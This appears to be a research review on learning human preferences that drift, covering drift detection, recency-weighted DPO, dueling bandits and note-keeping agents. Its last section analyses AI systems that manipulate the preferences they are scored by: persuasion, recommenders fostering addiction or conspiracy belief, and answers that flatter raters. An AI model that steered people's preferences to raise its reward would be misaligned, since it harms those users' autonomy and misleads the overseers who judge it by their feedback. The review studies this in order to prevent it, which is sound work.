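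In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Eiben and colleagues, 2025), 26 people used a joystick to teach a simulated arm to push a cube past an obstacle. They chose the starting positions for ten demonstrations, gave ten more from positions the robot requested, and then chose again. One group's robot requested gradually harder positions, and the other's requested positions where it was uncertain. In the first group, 54% said they changed their strategy afterwards, compared with 38% in the second. The robots' median success rate rose by 15 percentage points in the first group and not at all in the second. The two groups' demonstrations went to different learning algorithms, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better teaching from that of a better algorithm. No group practised without requests from the robot, so we also can't tell how much practice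 alone would have helped.

The joystick was hard to use. The median participant failed 5 times in the first group and 11 times in the second while giving the ten requested demonstrations. Other interfaces can be easier to learn. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students needed less practice to feel ready when they guided the robot arm by hand than when they controlled it remotely (p = 0.038). *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) compared four experts with groups of six novices who saw different displays of the robot's hand. The experts had shorter rotation and finger paths than any novice group, although the study was too small for statistical tests. An observer that ignored skill could attribute the shorter paths to the experts having a stronger dislike of unnecessary movement.

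### Has she improved or changed her mind?

An algorithm that lets the reward change over time, like those in the section on driving, can make the opposite mistake and treat better skill as a new preference. Suppose the owner takes the detour 55% of the time in her first week and 90% in her fourth. Under the Bradley–Terry model with fixed consistency $\beta$, her preference for the detour has grown from 0.2 to 2.2 points. But the choice probability depends only on $\beta$ times the reward gap, so a constant preference with an elevenfold rise in consistency fits her choices equally well. We couldn't tell which happened from any number of further choices between these two routes.

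Her choices between two routes that both avoid the laptop can help show what has changed. If she has become more consistent in general, a 60% preference for the shorter route should grow to about 99%. If only her concern for the laptop has changed, the preference should stay at 60%. This test would fail if she had improved only at one manoeuvre, such as steering around corners.

We could therefore also ask her to compare clips, which takes no skill with the controls. If she already preferred the detour on screen in week one, she probably wanted it all along and has since learned to drive it. We should repeat the comparisons later, because people can also get better at judging clips. Giles and Chan mention labellers who misunderstand their instructions at first. We could also give her an exercise with a known goal, such as following a line of tape across the desk. If her accuracy improves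 along with her detours, improved skill is the more likely explanation.

A record of what she experienced before each change is useful too, since a learner should change her behaviour in response to results. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, built a model of a learning demonstrator and applied it to decisions about which patients receive donated livers. It assumes that the true value of each medical feature is fixed while clinicians' beliefs about it change, and it estimates both from their decisions. The estimates can show when a feature started to influence decisions, for example after a new guideline. But the model attributes every such change to learning, so it cannot detect a change in what clinicians value. Applied to the owner, it would attribute her behaviour after she bought the spill-proof keyboard to learning about a reward that had not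 changed.

A beginner's corrections of the robot may be the most convenient evidence of what she cares about. If she stopped the arm in week one whenever it headed for the laptop, she already cared about the laptop, however badly she steered afterwards. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 876 corrections from 120 people and found that the timing and content of a correction carry different information. People's actions after taking over were particularly useful for inferring their goal, while the robot's behaviour beforehand was useful for predicting when they would step in. Wang and Fitzgerald did not study how corrections change with practice. A beginner may also intervene late because she hasn't yet learned to recognise where the arm is going.

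## Comparisons collected while preferences drift

Suppose the laptop's owner compares the detour with the straight route once a day for 100 days. She picks the detour on the first 70 days, then buys the spill-proof keyboard and picks the straight route on the last 30. A reward that favours the detour matches 70% of her answers overall, but none of the latest 30. If the arm acts on that reward tomorrow, it will take the route she no longer wants.

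In this case a purchase changed her mind. Other people's behaviour can do the same, as in the driving study, and so can the robot.

### Testing on the latest answers

Researchers often choose test answers at random. If they hold out 20 of her 100 answers, about 14 will come from before the purchase and 6 from after it. The other 80 contain the same mixture, so an algorithm that fits one fixed reward to them will estimate that she prefers the detour by about 0.85 points. It will correctly predict about 14 of the 20 test answers.

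This looks like a normal result for someone who makes errors, such as the owner in the first section, who picked the detour 73% of the time. A random test therefore gives nearly the same score for a person with steady preferences who sometimes errs and a person who never errs but has changed her mind.

A time-ordered test can tell these two people apart. Researchers train the reward on the first 80 answers and test it on the last 20. The learned reward still predicts about 70% of the steady person's answers, but none of the other person's. If the algorithm refits the reward every ten days and predicts the next ten answers, the results also show when the change happened, because its predictions for the other person are all correct up to day 70 and all wrong from day 71. Collecting more answers would correct the reward only slowly, because the old answers outnumber the new ones until day 140.

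Most real changes are less obvious than this. With 20 test answers, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about ten percentage points, which could easily hide a gradual change. Accuracy can also drop because later questions are harder, as the section on prediction explained.

### Asking the same question again

Repeated questions remove that second problem, because the clips are identical. Suppose the owner picks the route she prefers 90% of the time. If her preference hasn't changed, her two answers to the same question will match 82% of the time ($0.9^2+0.1^2$). If it has reversed, they will match 18% of the time. Ten repeated questions would usually be enough to tell whether her preference has stayed the same or reversed.

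A smaller change takes far more repeats to detect. If only 10% of her preferences have reversed, the match rate over all her questions falls from 82% to about 76%, and this difference reaches two standard errors after roughly 140 repeats.

Researchers also need to know the 82%, which depends on how consistent she is. They could estimate it by repeating some questions within a single session, when she is unlikely to have changed her mind, and compare it with the match rate for questions repeated weeks apart. But she may remember her answer from ten minutes ago, which would make her look more consistent than she is. Even a clear change in her answers doesn't show what caused it, as the kidney-allocation study in the first section found.

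### Giving old answers less weight

Once researchers suspect drift, they can give older comparisons less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models by extending direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices between two answers without fitting a separate reward function. An answer's implicit reward is high if the trained model gives it a higher probability than the original model did.

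For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $a$ and a rejected answer $a'$, the gap in implicit reward is

$$h_\theta(x,a,a')=\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(a\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a'\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(a'\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model, $\pi_{ref}$ is the original one and $\tau$ sets the scale. If $\tau=1$ and training has doubled the probability of $a$ and halved that of $a'$, the gap is about 1.39, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people pick $a$ 80% of the time.

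Ordinary DPO makes the observed choices as probable as possible and treats them all equally. The new method, NS-DPO (the NS stands for non-stationary), minimises a weighted loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x_i,a_i,a_i')\big).$$

Here $t_i$ is the time step of comparison $i$, $T$ is the present, and $\sigma(h)=1/(1+e^{-h})$. A comparison from the most recent step has weight 1, one from the step before has weight $\gamma$, and so on. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

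Over a long history, the total weight approaches $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the number of comparisons per time step. A factor of 0.9 keeps the equivalent of about 10 time steps of data, and a factor of 0.7 keeps about 3. In the owner's case, with one answer a day, a factor of 0.9 gives 96% of the total weight to the 30 answers since the purchase. With a factor of 0.99, those answers get only 41%, so the algorithm would still favour the detour. With 0.7, the last two answers carry 51% of the weight, so two careless answers could reverse the learned preference.

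The best factor depends on how fast preferences change. Son and colleagues assume that researchers know an upper limit $B_T$ on the total distance the true weights travel over $T$ steps. With $d$ weights, they recommend

$$\gamma=1-\sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}.$$

For a simple class of policies, the paper proves that the expected regret at time $T$ is then at most on the order of $d\,B_T^{1/2}n^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithms, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with 4 times as many at the usual rate for fixed preferences, $n^{-1/2}$. The proof also assumes that there are some comparisons from every time step and that the original model's answers vary enough to cover all the features that matter.

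The theorem's limit on regret shrinks as data accumulate only if the total drift, $B_T$, grows slowly. If a person's preferences keep drifting at a constant pace, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the limit rises. Actual regret might not rise, but the limit is no longer useful.

### Tests with constructed drift

Son and colleagues first tried the method on a small simulated problem with 16 possible answers and eight true weights. They generated 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The weights stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33, and then stayed fixed again. They tested on 100 comparisons from step 101, and compared the method with ordinary DPO and a sliding-window version of DPO that used only the last 33 or 50 steps.

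Ordinary DPO did worst. NS-DPO with factors of 0.7 and 0.9 reached accuracy similar to the sliding window's, but in fewer training steps. Its accuracy stayed above 80% for any factor from 0.5 to 0.97. The true weights moved about 3.1, so the formula's recommended factor is about 0.94.

The experiment's design probably explains some of this tolerance. The preferences had stopped changing 34 steps before the end of the data, so algorithms with a memory of 2, 10 or 30 steps all learned mostly from current preferences. A window of 33 steps covers almost exactly this final period. Preferences that were still changing at step 101 would have been a harder test, which Son and colleagues' theory also covers.

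They then trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on three datasets with artificial drift.

| Dataset | Earlier preferences | Later preferences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, survey questions on world issues | survey answers from the US | survey answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil | NS-DPO above 60% accuracy, methods that assume fixed preferences around 55% |
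| UltraFeedback, general prompts | labels from one reward model | labels from another reward model | NS-DPO above 50% however many labels changed |
| Helpful Harmless, prompts that may invite harmful answers | labels that favour helpfulness | labels that favour safety | NS-DPO more than 10 points ahead of ordinary DPO with gradual drift |

In every case, the test labels followed the final preferences. In the survey test, adding the time step to each prompt so the language model could infer the drift made no meaningful difference.

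When preferences changed suddenly and late, NS-DPO's lead over ordinary methods reached 20 percentage points, because it gives recent data more weight. If every label reverses at step 81 of 100, only a fifth of the training data has the new labels, so ordinary DPO learns the old ones. With the factor of 0.95 used for UltraFeedback, NS-DPO gives the last 20 steps 64% of the weight. But when no more than 70% of the UltraFeedback labels changed, NS-DPO did no better than ordinary DPO. Son and colleagues present this as evidence that weighting does no harm when drift is small. It also means that the method might not have helped with quite large changes in preferences.

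For sudden changes in the Helpful Harmless data, the factor came from a formula that includes the date of the change, which a researcher working with a real user wouldn't know. The formula gave each comparison from before the change less than 1% of the weight of the newest one.

These tests used survey answers from real people but simulated drift by blending the views of one country into those of another, so no individual's preferences changed. A real person might become more cautious about medical advice but keep all her other preferences. Weighting each comparison only by its age would then discard good data along with bad.

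### When the body changes and the goal does not

Researchers can also estimate from the data how quickly to discount old evidence. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, do this for assistive robots, such as a powered brace that helps a person walk. Their algorithm learns a forward model, which predicts how the robot's settings affect the person's body, for instance how much energy she uses. At the same time, it learns a reward over those outcomes from her comparisons.

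In the tests of drift, only the body's response to the brace changes. Suppose a wearer always wants to use less energy. On the first day, resisting a strong push from the brace tires her. After several hours of practice, the same push saves her energy. She now prefers the setting she used to reject, although her goal is the same. An algorithm that learned only which settings she liked would record a change in preferences.

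Park and Collins simulate this with a gradual shift from an initial response $f_0$ to a final one $f_\infty$:

$$f_t=e^{-t/T_*}f_0+\left(1-e^{-t/T_*}\right)f_\infty.$$

With $T_*\approx 67$, the shift is 95% complete after 200 comparisons. At two minutes each, these comparisons take 400 minutes, somewhat longer than the roughly 330 minutes that earlier research found people need to adapt to an exoskeleton.

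The algorithm doesn't receive $T_*$. It tries different values of a decay time $T_d$ and estimates how far the wearer had adapted at each measurement $i$ as $\hat\alpha_i=1-e^{-i/T_d}$. It then weights the measurements by how close this is to her estimated progress now:

$$\text{weight}_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{(\hat\alpha_i-\hat\alpha_{now})^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The number $h$ controls how quickly the weight falls, and a small minimum weight keeps any measurement from being ignored entirely. The algorithm picks the values of $T_d$ and $h$ that best predict held-out measurements.

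Suppose $T_d=67$, $h=0.2$ and the wearer has just made her 200th comparison. A measurement from comparison 20 has a relative weight of about 0.003, because her body responded very differently then. One from comparison 150 has a weight of 0.96, but under NS-DPO with a factor of 0.9 per comparison, its weight would be only 0.005. Park and Collins's rule makes better use of old data once the wearer has adapted, but it relies on her adapting only once. If she hurt her ankle at comparison 400, the rule would give nearly full weight to hundreds of measurements from before the injury.

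All 30 users in the tests were simulated. Late in the session, the learned weights predicted the body's response more accurately than no weighting, and about as well as weights based on the true rate of adaptation. Park and Collins plot the prediction errors and call the differences modest, partly because weighting can't reduce the error caused by measurement noise. However, the algorithm gives all the wearer's comparisons equal weight when it learns her reward, so it would be slow to detect the change if she started to care more about speed than about energy.

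Another test removed some of the ten outcomes from the data the algorithm used to learn the reward. When users cared about the missing outcomes, the learned reward got many more of their choices wrong. Including outcomes they didn't care about did much less harm. Park and Collins therefore suggest keeping any outcome that might plausibly matter.

A missing feature can also look like drift. Suppose the laptop's owner never minds the straight route when her cup has a lid, and in March she buys a cup with a lid. If the algorithm doesn't record lids, her preference will seem to reverse, and the algorithm may discount everything she said before March. With the lid as a feature, one fixed reward explains all her answers, and the old ones are still useful when she uses an open mug.

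### Agents that keep notes on a user

An agent can instead store preferences as written notes and revise them when the user corrects it. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents that work this way. An agent can ask a question before acting ("Which drink do you prefer?"), and the user can correct it afterwards.

Their evaluation has four phases. The agent first learns about its users through feedback, then faces new tasks without feedback. The researchers then change every user's preferences and let the agent learn again on the original training tasks. Finally, they test it on new tasks, again without feedback, and count an action as correct only if it fits the changed preferences.

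Liang and colleagues also measure the agent's average error rate over all rounds so far, which reflects how many mistakes a user has to put up with while the agent adapts. An agent that gets 60%, 30% and then 0% of its tasks wrong in three successive rounds has a final error rate of 0% but an average of 30%.

Language models given written descriptions of a person's tastes simulated the users, and no real people took part. In the shopping tasks, a rule-based program judged the purchases. The household tasks had 40 simulated users and the shopping tasks had 20.

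| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory, because it relied on outdated notes and stopped asking. The agents that received corrections recovered well.

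Comparing scores from before and after the change is risky, though. In the household tasks, the agent with no memory improved by 12.5 points after the change, so the new preferences were probably easier to guess. The agent with both kinds of feedback scored 70.5% before the change and 68.8% after, but its lead over the agent with no memory fell from 38 points to 24, which suggests a less complete recovery than its scores alone do. In the shopping tasks, its lead grew from about 14 points to 43. A better measure of adaptation would include an agent that starts learning from scratch after the change, to show how much the old notes help or hinder.

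Liang and colleagues also prove that if preferences change and an agent never uses corrections, its expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of tasks. If the agent updates after the first mistake following each change, it makes at most about one mistake per change. The proof assumes that the agent is never in doubt, so it has no reason to ask, and that a single correction fully reveals the new preference. Real corrections may reveal less. For example, "Not that one" rules out only one drink, and a new diet could make dozens of notes wrong at once.

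An agent could also repeat its questions on a schedule, even when nothing prompts it to. If it checked an old note every 20 tasks, a change would go unnoticed for about ten tasks on average. This would help with users who put up with mistakes instead of correcting them.

### How fast any method can follow

Every method in this section needs new answers before it can respond to a change. If the owner prefers one route by 1 point and her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, it takes about 15 answers for them to differ from an even split by two standard errors. If she prefers it by only 0.2 points, it takes about 400. At one answer a day, confirming the stronger preference would take about two weeks, and confirming the weaker one would take more than a year. In Park and Collins's simulations, even the best way of choosing questions needed about 413 comparisons to get 90% of the test choices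 right. At two minutes each, those comparisons would take almost 14 hours, and the wearer's goals would have to stay the same throughout.

Research on dueling bandits makes this limit precise. In a dueling bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly shows a person two of $K$ options and learns which one she prefers. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) divides time into stretches with fixed preferences, separated by changes at unknown moments, and judges each choice by the preferences that hold at the time. In the version studied by Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, the total regret after $T$ rounds is

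$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\delta_t(b_t,p_t)+\delta_t(b_t,q_t)\big].$$

In this formula, $b_t$ is the best option at time $t$, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the two on display. For any two options $u$ and $v$, $\delta_t(u,v)$ is the probability that the person picks $u$ over $v$, minus one half. The penalty is 0 for showing the best option twice and 0.5 for showing two options that always lose to it.

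The difficulty of the problem depends on which changes count. *ANACONDA* (2022) distinguishes between all changes in preferences, changes in which option is best, and significant changes. If the owner swaps her second and third favourite routes, only the count of all changes goes up. A change is significant once each option's total regret has reached $\sqrt{Km}$ over some stretch of $m$ rounds, where $K$ is the number of options. A brief change therefore has to be more severe to count as significant. With three options, the average regret must reach 0.1 per round over 300 rounds, or 0.32 per round over 30.

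*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2021) gives an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{SKT}$ for $S$ changes, $K$ options and $T$ rounds, and proves that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. If preferences change every $m$ rounds, the average regret per round is on the order of $\sqrt{K/m}$. For three options, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 0.1 if preferences change every 300 rounds and 0.32 if they change every 30. A longer history doesn't reduce this average, because it depends only on the number of options and the number of rounds between changes.

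| Result | Changes it counts | Growth of regret | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* | all $S$ changes | $\sqrt{SKT}$ | the algorithm needs $S$ in advance |
| *ANACONDA* | $\tilde L$ significant changes | $K\sqrt{\tilde L T}$ | no advance knowledge of $\tilde L$, but regular preferences |
| Suk and Agarwal, positive result | $\tilde L$ significant changes | $\sqrt{K(\tilde L+1)T}$ | no advance knowledge of $\tilde L$, but regular preferences |
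| Suk and Agarwal, negative result | no significant changes at all | at least $T/8$ | one option is best at each moment, but preferences are otherwise irregular |

"Regular" here means that if the owner ranks A above B and B above C, her preference for A over C is at least as strong as each of the other two preferences and no stronger than their sum. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this. For example, if A is 1 point better than B and B is 1 point better than C, $\delta$ is 0.23 for each neighbouring pair and 0.38 for A over C.

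Without these conditions, an algorithm may be unable to tell which option is safe, meaning never much worse than the best. Suppose that on some days the owner always picks A over C, but barely prefers A to B or B to C. On other days the order is reversed, and the two kinds of day are equally likely and occur at random. Over time, every comparison comes out even, as it did for the driver with two opposite moods. Here B is the safe option, but the answers would look the same if A were safe and B were one of the extremes. In their negative result, Suk and Agarwal prove that any algorithm must lose at least an eighth of a point per round on average in at least one of these situations.

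Even regular preferences can't be tracked if they reverse rapidly. If a Bradley–Terry user with strong preferences reversed them at random every day, every option would soon accumulate large regret. The number of significant changes would keep growing with $T$, so the positive result would guarantee very little.

These theorems apply to a small, fixed set of options. A robot that learns weights on a few features can generalise from one pair of routes to another, so it may need fewer answers than a bandit algorithm that treats each route separately. But it still can't learn about a change in preferences from answers given before the change.

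If a reward changes much faster than an algorithm updates its estimate, the algorithm may learn only an average of the different rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* proves this for the tracking algorithm mentioned in the section on driving, with the average weighted by how often each reward applies. If the reward changes at about the same pace as the updates, the estimate follows the changes. Suppose the owner prefers the detour by 1 point on 60% of days and the straight route by 1 point on the rest. On average she prefers the detour by 0.2 points, so an arm that acts on the average takes the detour every day and is wrong on 40% of them.

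## Systems that change the preferences they are judged by

In the examples so far, preferences changed for reasons outside the AI system's control, such as the purchase of a keyboard. A system can also change preferences itself. A recommender that fills someone's evenings with video may leave her wanting more video, and if she is asked afterwards, she will say she likes what she gets. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what it means to act on a person's preferences when the action can change them. This kind of influence changes the person's reward itself, unlike the training in the delivery game, which aimed to change only people's answers.

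### Three steps of reading or video

Suppose an assistant chooses what the laptop's owner does in three steps of free time. She values reading at 2 points a step and video at 1. At the first step only, the assistant can instead persuade her that video is better. If it does, that step is worth 0 by both her old and new preferences, and from then on she values reading at 0 and video at 5.

| Plan | By her original preferences | By her changed preferences | By the preferences she holds at each step |
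|---|---|---|---|
| Reading throughout | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Persuasion, then video twice | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Video throughout | 3 | 15 | 3 |

Reading scores 6 points and persuasion 2 by her original preferences. By her changed preferences, persuasion scores 10 and reading 0, and by the preferences she holds at each step, persuasion scores 10 and reading 6. Whether the assistant does what she prefers therefore depends on which preferences we mean. Video from the start, in the last row, is the best plan by her changed preferences, but under that plan nobody persuades her, so she never comes to have those preferences.

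Regret has the same problem. Persuading her has a regret of 4 points when measured by her original preferences, and letting her read has a regret of 4 points when measured by the preferences she holds at each step.

### A reward that depends on a state of mind

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$ of each next state, and a single reward function $R(s,a,s')$. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic-reward MDP,

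$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle,$$

in which the probabilities become $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$. Here $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, which includes anything in her that affects how she evaluates an action, such as her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. Each action can change both the outside world and $\theta$. Every $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which Carroll and colleagues take to be whatever a good reward-learning method would learn from her in that state. It can score any step, including steps she takes in a different state of mind.

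In an ordinary MDP, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. In a dynamic-reward MDP, we first have to choose which reward function scores each step. The problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The owner's free time is normatively ambiguous because reading the whole time is best by one of her reward functions and watching video the whole time is best by the other.

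We could make her state of mind part of the state and write one fixed rule, in which video is worth 1 before persuasion and 5 after it. This rule favours persuasion because it adds up the preferences she holds at each step. Choosing it still means choosing whose preferences count, without giving a reason for that choice.

The rule also assumes that a point means the same thing before and after the change. Suppose we subtract 4 from both of her new values, so that reading is worth −4 and video 1. Her choices after persuasion stay the same, but the persuasion plan now scores 2 instead of 10, so reading throughout scores higher. As the first section explained, comparisons between clips of equal length can't show which set of values is right.

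Carroll and colleagues give an example in which influencing a person's preferences raises the total score, even though the preferences before and after the influence both favour inaction. By the person's initial preferences, inaction is worth 5 points per step and influence 0. By the preferences that influence produces, inaction is worth 25 and influence 20. Over three steps, influencing the person twice and then stopping scores 45 (0 + 20 + 25) by the preferences held at each step, while inaction throughout scores 15.

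### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment. Most of them add up rewards over time and differ only in which preferences are used to score each step.

| Notion | Preferences that score each step | When it rewards unwanted influence | Harmless change it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | those the person holds at that step | when new preferences would yield higher scores | change that lowers later scores |
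| Final reward | those she holds at the end | as above, and her earlier objections don't count | change that lowers the final verdict |
| Initial reward | those she held at the start | when pursuing an old goal changes her for the worse | later changes of mind |
| Natural shifts reward | those she would have held without the system | when those preferences favour the influence | improvement beyond what would have happened anyway |
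| Constrained real-time reward | those she holds at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | never | all change due to the system |
| Myopic reward | those she holds now, for the next step only | when influence pays off immediately | change that pays off only later |
| Privileged reward | one set that the designer picks | when the designer picks badly, or pursuing that set changes her for the worse | change that the chosen set scores badly |
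| ParetoUD | every set she could come to hold | never, if it harms her by any of these sets | change that any one set scores below inaction |

In the reading example, real-time and final reward favour persuasion. Initial and myopic reward favour reading, as do the natural-shifts and constrained versions if she would have kept preferring to read. But relying on a person's original preferences is not always safe, as another example from the paper, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will hate it once he does. Initial, natural-shifts and myopic reward all favour pushing him into poetry, while real-time reward favours leaving him alone.

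Optimizing a person's initial reward can also trap them in their initial preferences. Bob, another of the paper's characters, can become a conspiracy theorist if the system shows him conspiracy theories. If he already is one when the system learns his reward, the policy that maximizes that reward keeps showing him the theories and draws him back in if he loses interest. Relearning the reward later may not help, because he may still say he wants more of them.

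Final reward resembles the usual way of training language models on human feedback, because people judge an answer after reading it. If the answer has flattered or misled them, that influences their judgement. The resemblance is loose, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, because most training methods combine feedback from many people in many states of mind.

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal (UD stands for unambiguous desirability). A policy $\pi$ has to do at least as well as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have:

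$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{noop})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward by $R_\theta$ and $\pi_{noop}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it rules out any that another one beats by some reward function and at least equals by all the others. This allows some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. By every set of preferences Taylor could end up with, either career is better than staying stuck, so the system may encourage either.

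In the reading example, the result depends on what the owner would do without the assistant. If she would do something worth 0 by both sets of preferences, persuasion is at least as good as inaction, but it fails because video throughout scores higher on both (3 and 15 points, against 2 and 10). If she would read anyway, inaction scores 6 and 0, and only reading passes. This caution is typical, and in the conspiracy example only inaction passes.

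Carroll and colleagues also argue that no formula of this kind can give the right answer in every case. Suppose a personal-training assistant can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to work out. She doesn't want nudges now, but she will be glad of them once she is energised. The numbers are the same as in Bob's example. By the original preferences, inaction is worth 10 points a step and influence −100. By the new ones, inaction is worth −100 and influence 100. A rule that uses only these numbers has to treat the two cases alike, though many people would accept a nudge for Diana but not conspiracy theories for Bob. Because the researchers made up these examples and chose the numbers, the examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

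### How far ahead the system plans

The planning horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards a system takes into account. With a horizon of one step and real-time reward, the assistant lets the owner read, because reading is worth 2 points and persuasion 0. With two steps, persuasion scores higher, at 5 points to 4, and with ten steps the totals are 45 to 20. If persuading her took ten steps instead of one, it would score higher than reading only with a horizon of at least 17 steps.

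Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for problems with two reward functions, no chance events and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average without it, every policy that maximises real-time reward will influence the person when the horizon is long enough.

Shortening the horizon isn't a complete solution, because some influence increases reward immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and makes the reader trust the site less later. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click ignores the lost trust, but one with a longer horizon can account for it. The paper cites this as one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. However, a longer horizon might let a recommender learn to make people addicted.

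It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time, picking whichever it predicts will lead to the most viewing over the whole session. If engineers keep retraining it on the results, it learns which videos lead to more viewing later. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under idealised conditions, this process converges to the policy a long-horizon planner would choose. The recommender's effective horizon is therefore the whole session.

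### What the remedies need to know

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites Kanwal and Tran's argument that alignment research should focus on regulating how AI systems affect the development of people's preferences. The paper also warns of the opposite danger, that a system tied to people's past preferences will match their current ones less and less as society changes.

One remedy is to limit the system's influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy, and limits both the total difference and the speed of change. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the owner in the reading example picks video 27% of the time before persuasion and 99% afterwards, a difference of 72 percentage points. A speed limit of 10 points a week would still let the assistant make the whole change in eight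 weeks, so the limit on the total is also needed. Neither limit separates bad influence from good, though, and a tutor who gives a child a love of mathematics might cause just as large a change.

A limit like this requires a baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* accepts that the right one depends on the person's culture and stage of development. Even what counts as "doing nothing" can be unclear. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

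The natural baseline is how the person's preferences would have developed without the system. Nobody can observe this for someone who used the system, so it has to be estimated with a model. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by Carroll and others, learns such a model from users' behaviour and penalises recommenders that move preferences away from what it defines as "safe shifts". In simulations, the penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to these shifts. The paper suggests checking whether the model predicts what people do. This is useful, but a model could correctly predict what the owner watches with the recommender and still be wrong about what she would have wanted without it.

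A third remedy is to act on the preferences a person would endorse on reflection, if they were calm, well informed and free of bias. This is a form of privileged reward. It fits the intuition that Bob's original preferences and Diana's energised ones deserve more weight, but nobody is ever in that ideal state of mind, so researchers can't collect answers from it. Carroll and colleagues point out that one philosopher's version of the ideal judge would have to be omniscient. Researchers could instead correct ordinary answers for bias, but they would need an accurate model of every bias. Designers who disagree about what counts as a bias would also infer different "reflective" preferences for the same person.

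### Experiments with people

A randomized experiment can estimate a system's average effect on people's preferences, even though we can't observe what any one person would have wanted without the system. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this for emotional support in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In two experiments, participants chose whether to discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect was in the same direction whichever partner people had originally chosen.

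This is strong evidence that the conversations affected later choices, but the AI conversation may not have caused most of the effect. The group sizes in the paper's statistical tests imply that about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen an AI at the start. The share therefore barely changed in the AI group and fell by about 17 points in the human group. This comparison is rough because the questions asked before and after differed slightly, and some people might have answered differently the second time anyway. A third group that talked to nobody would have shown how much each kind of conversation contributed.

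It's also unclear whether people's preferences changed or only their beliefs. After talking to an AI, participants rated its emotional support about one point higher than they had expected. They may have wanted the same thing as before and learned that an AI could provide it, like the beginners who learned to steer the robot arm. A dynamic-reward MDP can represent either change as a change in $\theta$, but most people would worry less about a system that corrects a mistaken belief than one that changes preferences.

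The conversation ratings give a reason to be cautious about tests that rely on ratings. On most measures, people rated the AI above the human partners only if they had originally chosen the AI. Shi and colleagues used a language model to score the empathy in the AI's replies and found no difference between replies to people who had chosen an AI and replies to those who hadn't. People therefore gave different ratings to behaviour that seems to have been equally empathetic.

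The same paper reports a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. This suggests the effect isn't limited to the minutes after a chat. But every group used ChatGPT, so the study can't show how their preferences would have developed without it.

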